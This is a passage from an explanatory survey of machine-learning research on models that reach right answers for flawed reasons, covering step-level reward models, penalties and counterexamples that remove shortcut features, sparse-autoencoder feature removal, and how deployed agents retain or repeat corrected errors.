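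Han and colleagues tested three planners, and the method gave each one higher average accuracy than rewarding the executor's success alone. The gains were 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on programming and 0.8 to 4.5 on mathematics. But accuracy doesn't measure how many right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. A planner that includes the correct answer in a bad argument would help the executor a great deal, and only the quality score would count against it.

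### Errors that the model repairs

A grader that penalizes the first error may also penalize a model for noticing its mistakes. Abandoning a bad idea is good reasoning, and training should not discourage it.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* proposes a step scorer that allows for repair. For each step $t$, it estimates the probability $a_t$ that the step breaks a valid argument and the probability $b_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the argument is valid after step $t$ is then

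$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1 - a_t) + (1 - v_{t-1})\,b_t, \quad v_0 = 1.$$

Suppose the first step is probably fine ($a_1 = 0.1$), so $v_1$ is 0.9. The second step contains a likely error ($a_2 = 0.8$, $b_2 = 0$), which lowers $v_2$ to 0.18. The third step appears to correct the error ($a_3 = 0.1$, $b_3 = 0.7$), so $v_3$ recovers to about 0.74. A scorer that treated everything after the first error as invalid would have kept the score low.

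The scorer learns from PRM800K's human labels for individual steps and from a larger set of solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. For the second group, training pushes the final $v$ towards 1 when the answer is right. This is risky with flawed positives, because the scorer may learn to treat a miracle step that lands on the right answer as a repair. The researchers used solutions that a language model had already filtered for quality, which should reduce this problem but can't rule it out. They report an average gain of 2.1% over an established process reward model when they used the scorer in reinforcement learning.

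Another approach is to train the solver to recover from errors. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) started solutions with a deliberately wrong step and rewarded Qwen3-4B if it still reached the right answer. On 100 new problems with faulty openings, it solved 24%, compared with 19% after ordinary training. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could be chance. The reward also depended only on the final answer, which a model can reach by recalling it as well as by finding the mistake. In an earlier trial, accuracy was 31% when a language model gave partial credit for steps, compared with 34% when the researchers rewarded final answers.

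### New problems and new subjects

The best evidence that better reasoning carries over to new problems comes from mathematics. With FAPO, the share of flawed solutions fell on both AIME exams, and rubric training increased verified success on four test sets. Both trained models worked without the grader during testing, so they had learned something they could apply on their own.

The evidence from other subjects is weaker. FAPO trained its model only on mathematics, but accuracy also rose by 5 points on programming problems and by 2 on GPQA's science questions. However, 42% of the right answers on GPQA had flawed reasoning, compared with 45.7% without the penalty, so most of whatever the model had learned about sound reasoning in mathematics did not carry over to GPQA.

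One possible explanation is that GPQA is multiple choice, and a weak argument reaches the right answer more easily when there are few to choose from (see section two). The other is that the model learned to avoid particular mathematical faults, such as dividing by an unknown that might be zero, which have no counterpart in chemistry questions. Asking the same science questions without the options would help to distinguish between these explanations.

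Extending the training to other subjects requires a grader that is competent in them. The rubric method dropped every problem where Gemini's answer differed from the reference, so it trained only on problems that Gemini could apparently solve. Mathematics has plenty of those, but a solver that approaches its grader's level will run short of them. A grader that stays fixed while the solver improves may also start to give low marks to valid but unfamiliar arguments.

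## Can a model be corrected by correcting the features it relies on?

An image classifier doesn't produce reasoning steps that someone could grade, but it can still be right for a bad reason. For example, the methods of section four might show that it identifies horses by a copyright tag in the picture. Labelling the picture "horse" can't correct this, because the model already gives that label. Researchers have tried three other ways to correct it. They penalise the model for reacting to the tag, train it on pictures in which they have altered the tag, or find the internal feature that responds to the tag and switch it off.

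### A penalty for using the wrong part of the input

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the complaint into the loss, the number that training tries to make small. A person marks parts of the training inputs as irrelevant, and training then minimises

$$L = E + \lambda_1 P + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where

$$E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}, \qquad P = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2, \qquad s_n = \sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}.$$

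The index $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the parts of an input (pixels, say) and $k$ over the possible classes. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. The value of part $d$ in example $n$ is $x_{nd}$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

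$E$ is the usual prediction error, and the term with $\theta$ is a standard way to keep parameters small. The new term, $P$, penalises the model for being sensitive to any part of an example that a person has marked. In this term, $s_n$ is a number that summarises the model's output for example $n$, and the derivative measures how much $s_n$ would change if part $d$ changed slightly.

Suppose two networks both give a picture of a 7 a probability of 0.9 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 3. Their prediction error is the same, $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105. In the first network, raising the shade of a grey patch in the corner by one unit adds 3 to the log-odds of "7". The derivative used in the penalty is then 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −2.4. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.4², or 0.576. The second network ignores the patch, so its penalty is zero. Outcome feedback on this picture is the same for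 both networks, but the new loss also penalizes the first for relying on the patch.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the shade alone was enough to identify the digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random.

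| Pictures | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 98% | 96% |
| Digits with squares, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |

When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for plain digits. They got a similar result after joining breast tumour records to measurements of iris flowers so that the species of flower corresponded to the diagnosis. A network trained without the penalty got 92% of the test records right, but 81% when they removed the flower measurements. With the penalty, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test records included those measurements.

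$\lambda_1$ is hard to set because developers normally choose the value that does best on held-out examples. If those examples contain the same shortcut, the best-scoring value may be one that leaves the network relying on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. In their experiments, a value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but with a far larger value the network did no better than guessing.

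### How many marks it takes, and what a mark can't express

Correcting a model takes more than one marked image. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about the top row. Without correction, the network always learned the corner rule. To make it learn the top-row rule instead, they had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data. With fewer marked images or a weaker penalty for using the corners, the network often used a mixture of the two rules. They reduced the number needed to 50 by including some marked images in every training batch.

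The marks also have to refer to a particular place in the input, so nobody can mark a blur that covers the whole picture. And they only address how the network responds to small changes. A network could in principle give a steady answer around each shade of the grey square it saw in training, but change its answer at some shade in between. A low penalty by itself doesn't rule this out, though the test with random shades suggests it wasn't a serious problem in that case.

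Marking a feature as irrelevant also can't correct a model that uses a relevant feature in the wrong direction. Ross and colleagues cite a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted how likely pneumonia patients were to return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowers this risk, because the patients with asthma in the data had received better care for that reason. Asthma is in fact dangerous for pneumonia patients. Marking it as irrelevant would stop the model from treating it as protective, but would also stop the model from learning that it is dangerous. Ross and colleagues mention marks that indicate the direction of a feature's effect as a possible extension.

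They also suggest a method for when nobody knows which reasons are wrong: training a model, marking the features it was most sensitive to, training another model to avoid relying on those features, and repeating until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. This produces a set of models that are accurate for different reasons. An expert must then choose among them, because the procedure would discard good reasons as readily as bad ones. On the digits with grey squares, one round was enough to restore normal accuracy.

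### Putting a person in the loop

Ross and colleagues' loss takes the marks as given. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe a procedure for collecting them, called *explanatory interactive learning*:

1. A program trains the model on the labelled examples it has so far.
2. It picks a new example whose label would be informative.
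3. The model predicts a label, and an attribution method shows which parts of the input the prediction rested on.
4. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, she supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted. If both are right, she does nothing.
5. The program turns her correction into training material, trains the model again and returns to step 2, until the money runs out or the model is good enough.

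Step 2 is a weak point if the aim is to catch flawed positives. Schramowski and colleagues point out that programs of this kind usually pick examples on which the model is uncertain. But a shortcut tends to make a model confident. A classifier that recognises horses by the tag will be confident about a tagged horse, so the program may never show that picture to a person.

In step 5, the program can use the marks in the penalty described above, or it can make *counterexamples*. For each marked part, it copies the example several times, changes that part in each copy, and keeps the label. For example, it can turn an image of a horse with a tag into several images with noise where the tag was, all still labelled "horse".

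A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it scores a picture as $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$, where $\phi_1$ measures the animal and $\phi_2$ the tag. If two copies of a picture that differ only in their tag values, $p$ and $q$, must get the same score, then $w_2(p - q) = 0$, so $w_2 = 0$. Real training only requires both copies to be on the right side of the boundary, so it pushes $w_2$ towards zero but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

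The changes have to break the link with the label. One option that Schramowski and colleagues list is to fill the marked part with its value from another example of the *same* class. For a cue that never varies within a class, this puts the cue straight back. Random values avoid the problem, and they used those in their own test, on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey squares:

| Correction | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
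|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| 1 counterexample per picture | 93% | 82% |
| 3 per picture | 92% | 85% |
| 5 per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Penalty | 89% | 85% |

Adding one altered copy of each picture produced most of the improvement, and adding three worked as well as the penalty. But a program played the user in place of a person and corrected every training picture without a mistake, so the test shows what perfect and complete feedback can do.

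Schramowski and colleagues also went back to the tagged horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found that an older type of classifier used the tag but their deep network did not. The deep network in the new study, trained on five kinds of object, did use it. After training with the penalty, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. A fall like this is hard to interpret when the test pictures also contain the tag, because a model that stops using a working shortcut should lose some accuracy.

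### Sugar beet leaves

The study's main experiment is about plant disease. The researchers cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot, and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed each disc on five consecutive days with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range. This gave 2,410 images. About half of the infected samples had visible spots.

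A neural network distinguished infected leaves from healthy ones with a balanced accuracy of 99%, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Heatmaps showed that, for infected samples, the network was using the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the cue was real, but it would be useless in a field.

A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background is always a wrong reason. From that one judgement, a program could generate the marks for every image by masking everything outside the leaf. The researchers then retrained the network with a version of the penalty applied to its last image-processing layer instead of to the pixels. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%, and the heatmaps now highlighted the leaf, often the spots themselves.

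Heatmaps are weak evidence here, since the penalty acts on the very quantities from which the researchers computed them, and they also chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the heatmaps. A better check is to change the agar. They had no images without the confounding agar, so they painted over the background of the test images with a uniform colour:

| New background | Ordinary network | Corrected network |
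|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the agar | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the second background, the ordinary network did no better than chance, while the corrected one kept most of its accuracy, scoring 8 to 13 points lower than on the original images. Some of that drop may have occurred because the painted images look odd, and some because the network still relies on the background.

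The same correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the images. The researchers tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000 and could not get the colour-image network to ignore the agar completely. They attribute this to missing information, because the network given all the wavelengths found its evidence of infection mostly outside the visible range, where the colour images have no data. A penalty can discourage a model from using the wrong features, but the model needs valid features to use instead.

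### Whether people care about the reasons

Schramowski and colleagues also asked how explanations affect trust. They showed 106 people 30 tiny black-and-white images, each with a supposed AI's verdict and the correct answer. The participants knew the true rule, that both top corners had to be white. The AI's accuracy rose from 50% in the first ten images to 100% in the last ten. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw red dots marking the pixels the AI was using, and these dots settled on the correct corners. For a third group, the dots settled on the wrong pixels.

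Trust that the AI had learned the rule rose in the groups that saw no dots or correct dots. It did not change significantly in the group that saw wrong dots, even though every verdict at the end was right, and that group's overall trust was lower than in both other groups. So people do trust an AI less when it reaches right answers for wrong reasons, at least when they know the rule and two red dots show them the reason. In the harder case of the dog-breed classifiers in section four, people mostly needed a warning as well. Nobody in this study corrected anything, so it does not show whether ordinary users give good feedback.

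### Two assumptions

Schramowski and colleagues state two assumptions behind their procedure. The explanations must be faithful, and so must the feedback.

If a heatmap highlights the tag when the model is using the fence, the person will correct a fault that doesn't exist and leave the real one in place. This is hard to detect because, as Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, checking an explanation against the truth would require knowing how the model decides, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. The worry is practical, since Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms in which heatmaps highlighted tags that a model didn't use.

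The feedback can fail because experts don't always know the right reasons. Nobody can say with confidence where to look on a leaf that was infected nine days ago and has no spots yet. This is a reason to ask experts only what is *wrong*. The physiologist could be sure that the agar was a wrong reason without knowing what early infection looks like.

### Penalties without a marked shortcut

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tests several penalties that developers use in the hope of countering a shortcut without having to identify it first. It therefore shows what happens when no one marks the inputs. It does not test Ross and colleagues' loss, because these penalties act on the weights that a model gives to its features, while that loss acts on the model's sensitivity to marked inputs.

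In their set-up, an expert has listed some features that really influence the outcome. A pre-trained network supplies further features, an unsorted mix of valid ones and shortcuts. The *L1* penalty adds up the absolute weights of the unsorted features, and *L2* adds up their squares. *EYE* combines the two in a way that favours the listed features. The *causal-effect* penalty is like L2, but it divides each squared weight by an estimate of how much the feature affects the outcome, so features with little effect are penalised more heavily.

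Suppose the outcome is the sum of two valid but unsorted features, and a shortcut always equals that sum in the training data. A model that puts a weight of $a$ on each valid feature and $1-a$ on the shortcut then fits that data perfectly for any $a$, so the choice of penalty alone determines $a$.

| Penalty | What it minimises | Weight on each valid feature | Weight on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
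| L1 | $2\lvert a\rvert + \lvert 1-a\rvert$ | 0 | 1 |
| L2 | $2a^2 + (1-a)^2$ | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Causal-effect, with the shortcut's effect put at 0.001 and the others at 1 | $2a^2 + 1000(1-a)^2$ | 0.998 | 0.002 |

L1 prefers few features, and one shortcut is cheaper than two valid features. L2 spreads the weight over all three.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial data. When the shortcut was correlated only with the listed features, all the penalties suppressed it, because features with a smaller penalty, or none, carried the same information. When the shortcut was correlated with valid features that nobody had listed, or with the outcome directly, only the causal-effect penalty suppressed it. In the case of unlisted features, L1, L2 and EYE increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

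The causal-effect penalty's success needs a large qualification because the researchers had in practice specified which feature was the shortcut. In these experiments, they set its effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1. They acknowledge that the method depends on accurate estimates, and that bad ones can make a model rely on shortcuts. The penalties also did worse in a small neural network than in a linear model, and they failed in the network even when the shortcut was correlated only with listed features.

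The penalties had mixed results on real data. They worked at a suitable strength on handwritten digits whose colour gave away the answer. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "not" were the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 weakened the shortcut's influence but also made the predictions worse. For predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care, the researchers had made ten shortcuts from the answer itself, and the penalties had trouble removing them.

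The harm to valid features follows from the mathematics of L2, which shrinks the weight of every unsorted feature. In the data, a valid feature that nobody has listed looks just like a shortcut. A person's mark supplies the information needed to distinguish them, much as the 0.001 did in the experiments.

### Switching features off inside the model

If a language model uses gender to guess someone's profession from a biography, the evidence may be "she" in one text, a first name in another and a women's college in a third. Because there is no fixed part of the input to mark, it makes more sense to look inside the model for the part that responds to all of these cues.

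Single neurons are usually no help, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an internal state $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is present. $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the reconstruction error. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large totals of $f_i$, so only a few features are active at a time. People can often name these features.

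In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to correct a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. They first find the features that matter to the classifier's decisions. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's error on a text when they set $f_i$ to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. A person then looks at the texts in which each important feature is most active and the words whose probability changes most without it, and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. They permanently switch off the irrelevant features, and can then retrain the classifier on the same data.

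The researchers tested SHIFT on a worst case, in which every professor in the training biographies was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and no amount of outcome feedback on these texts could separate gender from profession. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT identified 67 important features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

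| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender is how often the classifier would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

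Since the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also give the accuracy for people who fit the training pattern and people who don't. Before the correction, the classifier correctly labeled about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. With the 55 features off, accuracy fell to about 93% for the people the shortcut had worked for and rose to about 85% for the others.

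After retraining on only the original, unbalanced biographies, the classifier performed as well as one trained on balanced biographies. With the gender features turned off, the best remaining way to fit the labels was evidently to rely on profession.

The result depended on using features rather than neurons. When Marks and colleagues tried the same method with neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up. They then picked 55 neurons using the gender labels of the balanced test texts, an advantage SHIFT does not have, and still reached only 75.5% accuracy on profession.

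The researchers present SHIFT as a way to remove a shortcut without first knowing what it is. The procedure does allow that, but the test doesn't quite show it, because they had planted the shortcut and would have recognised a gender feature at once. They might have mistaken a subtler cue for a relevant one. The method also can't act on anything in $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, which made up 1 to 15% of the variation in the internal states.

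### Cheaper inspection

A person can read 67 features in a morning, but larger models may need more to be read. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the reading. They wanted to compare sparse autoencoders, but their result also gives some idea of how hard the judgement is. They compared Claude's ratings with their own on 60 examples and adjusted the instructions where the two differed. Agreement ended at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to miss real connections. In SHIFT, missing a feature's connection with the profession means switching off good evidence.

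Another way to save effort is to give the person fewer features to read. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do this with CircuitLasso, which never switches anything off during the search. It records the features' activity once and fits a regression that predicts the label from them under an L1 penalty. Most weights become zero, and a person inspects the features with the largest ones. The researchers repeated the test with professors and nurses on three models:

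| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected, SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Features selected, CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| Computing time, SHIFT | 258 s | 371 s | 908 s |
| Computing time, CircuitLasso | 37 s | 47 s | 107 s |
| Profession, SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Profession, CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Profession, SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
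| Profession, CircuitLasso and retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

CircuitLasso selected about a sixth fewer features and took roughly an eighth of the computing time. The computing time excludes the time a person spends reading the features, which is surely longer than either program takes, so the shorter list may matter more in practice than the faster search.

An L1 regression tends to keep one of several overlapping features and drop the rest, as in the small example above, so it could have missed some of the gender features. It doesn't seem to have missed much, because accuracy on gender ended between 50 and 53% for all three models.

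The Gemma results show that on larger models, the "optional" last step of retraining is necessary. With the features off and no retraining, the classifiers hardly used gender any more, but they were also poor at identifying professions. On Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues got 77.5% accuracy, and only 50.5% for the worst group. A simpler method that classifies texts by their similarity to a list of named concepts got 90.1%. Either the switched-off features also carried evidence about the profession, or the classifier had put too little weight on such evidence to do well without gender. Retraining raised accuracy to 95.1%, which suggests that most of the evidence was still there.

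### Penalty, counterexample or removal

| | Penalty | Counterexamples | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | Which part of an input is irrelevant | Which part is irrelevant, and how to change it without changing the right label | What an internal feature stands for, and whether it belongs to the task |
| What it costs | Marks on many examples, a strength to tune, and retraining | Several new examples for each marked part, and retraining | A sparse autoencoder, the reading of dozens of features, and usually retraining |
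| Which models it suits | Those with usable gradients | Any | Those with a good sparse autoencoder |
| What one correction covers | The marked example, and others only as far as training generalises | The altered copies, and others only as far as training generalises | Every input |

The last row matters most for whether an error comes back. With penalties and counterexamples, the person corrects cases, and the model has to generalise from them. With the coloured images, the network needed 50 to 1,000 marked cases to change its rule. The sugar beet network needed only one decision from the physiologist, because a program could apply it to all the images. Where a cue moves around or changes its appearance, someone has to mark it repeatedly.

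Removing a feature works on all inputs, including those nobody has examined, but it also prevents legitimate uses of the feature. A classifier that has lost its gender features can't use them even when the patient's sex is proper evidence, as it may be for some of the diagnoses in section four. A penalty can spare such cases, because a person can mark a cue as irrelevant in one example and leave it unmarked in another.

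The methods also differ in the work they require. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing to train, but each model needs only one, and others can reuse it. The penalty requires new work for every new shortcut, and the corrected sugar beet network also needed 200 to 280 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary one. Counterexamples need the least technical setup and work even with models that have no gradients, but somebody must be able to make them. Painting over a tag is easy, but rewriting a biography so that only the person's gender changes takes more care, and the equivalent edit to an X-ray may be impossible.

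All three methods deal with the cue that the person has found, and a model may have others in reserve (see section nine).

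## Does a system already in use remember a correction?

People discover many reasoning errors only after a model is deployed as an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a calendar. Suppose an agent fills in expense claims and converts every foreign payment at today's exchange rate instead of the rate on the day of purchase. An employee notices and corrects it. Whether the agent makes the same mistake next month depends on whether and where the correction is stored.

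### Three places for a correction

The simplest place to keep a correction is the current conversation. The correction becomes part of the model's *context*, the text it reads before it writes, and the agent can follow it at once. But the model's weights stay the same, so when the employee opens a new session, the agent starts without the correction and is as likely to use the wrong rate as before.

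A correction lasts longer if it is stored as a note. The *harness*, the program that runs the model and its tools, saves a line such as "use the rate on the day of purchase" and adds it to the context of later sessions. The third place to store a correction is the model's weights, which a short round of training can adjust.

| Where the correction goes | What happens in the next session | Main weakness |
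|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The agent starts without it | Every new session needs the correction again |
| A stored note | The agent has it if the harness finds the note and adds it to the context | Notes compete for space, and the model may not act on them |
| The weights | The agent has it whenever the changed weights are in use | Training takes computing power and can damage other abilities |

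*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers with web search, file inspection and other tools. The full records of the agent's failures and its reflections on them were more than ten times too long for the model's context. A condensed file of lessons fitted, but lessons in the weights worked better. They also beat reflections placed directly in the context, by 10.3 percentage points. But a person can read and check a written note, and the note still works after the developer switches to another model.

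### A failed call left in the conversation

Even within one conversation, a correction can backfire. When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the context and lets the model continue, on the assumption that the message will help the model avoid repeating the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested that assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

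To give every model the same mistakes, Gumaan took correct calls to a set of simulated office tools and spoiled them, for example by leaving out a required argument. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the spoiled call and $e$ the error message. The change in the model's tendency to write that call is

$$D = \log P(a \mid C, a, e) - \log P(a \mid C).$$

If the message works as intended, $D$ is negative. It was positive for all six models and averaged 17.4, equivalent to multiplying the probability of each token in the call by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The models' most probable output repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of the items on average, up from 0% before the failure. This rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to 0% for two of the others.

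The record of a failure contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also gave the models a neutral message, $n$, which acknowledged the call without saying how it went. The change then splits into two parts:

$$D = \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, n) - \log P(a \mid C)}_{\text{copied text}} + \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, e) - \log P(a \mid C, a, n)}_{\text{failure message}}.$$

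These are the results for one model, SmolLM2-360M, on the tool calls and on a second task, in which the failed action was a faulty Python program and the message was the real output of the Python interpreter:

| Task | Copied text | Failure message | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | +16.08 | +2.54 | +18.62 |
| Code repair | +71.02 | −0.67 | +70.35 |

The totals for code repair are larger mainly because a program has many more tokens than a tool call. Across all six models, the copied text accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The failure message made the models slightly more likely to repeat a failed call, perhaps because it has to name the tool and the argument again. In code repair, the interpreter's message made the model less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the copied text had an opposite effect about a hundred times as large. When Gumaan removed the program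 from the context and left only a description of what had gone wrong, the models became less likely to write it again.

Neither a longer error message that named the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of a repeat. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the error message made a repeat a little more likely. A person who quotes a faulty step while correcting it might have the same effect, but Gumaan tested only automatic messages.

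Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks and make its own mistakes:

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failed one |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
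| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Keeps everything but blocks the exact text of failed calls | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed step produced by far the most repetition, even though it seems like the cleanest remedy. Deletion restores the context that led to the mistake, so a model that always writes its most probable output will make the same mistake again. Some randomness in the output would make this less likely.

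Less repetition did not mean more success. The instruction solved four more tasks than the usual record and blocking repeats solved none, although the instruction's effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. In one run with repeats blocked, the model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message to the end, which made every call new but did not stop any from failing.

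These models are far smaller than the ones behind most agents in use, and within each model family the effect shrank as size grew. Gumaan fitted a line to this trend that reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but showed that leaving out a single model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. The experiment therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size at which the problem disappears.

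### Notes that carry an error forward

An agent on a long task may keep a running summary and rewrite it after every step, using the previous summary, its last action and what it now observes. An error in one summary is then part of the input to the next. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two false claims through one series of these summaries, written by an agent working on a simulated science task.

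At one point, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The new summary corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot. That claim remained through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared, without the summary ever recording that the pot was empty. The corrected location later became wrong again, although the agent had not left the kitchen.

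Choi and colleagues call the first pattern "persistence", the second "recurrence" and the disappearance of the claim "omission". Recurrence is the only one in which an error returns after the agent has corrected it, and here it happened within a single task. Omission can look like a correction in a later summary, but the agent has lost the claim without learning the truth. The researchers chose this run after seeing it, so it shows that such errors occur, but not how often.

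Choi and colleagues also tried four extra training goals for the model that writes the summaries. One, which trains the model to predict a reward-related label from its internal state, raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. Another, which directly penalises the model for reacting too strongly to altered summaries, reached 48.6. These gains may not come from better summaries, because the same model also chooses the agent's actions. They also did not measure whether false claims became rarer.

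Notes that pass from one task to the next raise a further problem, because an agent can infer a false rule from its experience and then follow it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text. Three models went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and task set after the last round:

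| What the agent keeps | Success on separate tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of its past attempts and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries inferred from the records | 49.0% |
| Both records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records only, with fresh guidance for each task that it then discards | 59.9% |

The title overstates the results, since every kind of memory beat having none on average. But adding inferred rules to the records lowered success from 53.5% to 49.3%. The last method also includes a selector that uses past outcomes to decide whether the agent should receive guidance and of what kind, so its lead doesn't come only from discarding the guidance. A closer comparison changed only whether the agent stored its guidance, and discarding it was better in all four settings. It raised success by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks (from 26.7% to 54.7%) and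 by 3.3 points for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suspect that an agent can relearn a deleted error from its own past work, a loop they call *error reproduction*. In the expenses example, the agent might store the rule "convert at today's rate" and fill in twenty claims that way. If someone then deletes only the rule, the twenty claims stay on record, and the agent can infer the same rule again when it next looks through them for guidance.

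The evidence for this loop is suggestive. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if the agent did at least five points worse on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on the others. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often, by up to 55 points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both parent and descendant look harmful. The researchers also don't report how many rules each group contained, and they describe the link as an association.

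Their own method also leaves part of the problem unsolved. It discards the guidance but keeps the records of what the agent did under it, and those records don't show whether the actions were right.

### A lesson in the weights

Kansal and colleagues' method, Self-Direction, puts each lesson into a small add-on to the model's weights:

1. The agent fails a task, and a grader, a user or the agent's own check reports the failure.
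2. The agent reads the record of its attempt, works out a lesson and writes up to 24 short examples of instructions with the right responses.
3. A training program fits an add-on to these examples while the original weights stay fixed.
4. The harness stores the add-on together with a description of the task.
5. When the agent fails a task with a similar description, the harness loads the matching add-on for the next attempt. If that fails too, it removes the add-on and lets the original model try once more.

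The add-on is a *low-rank adapter*. If a layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + BAx,$$

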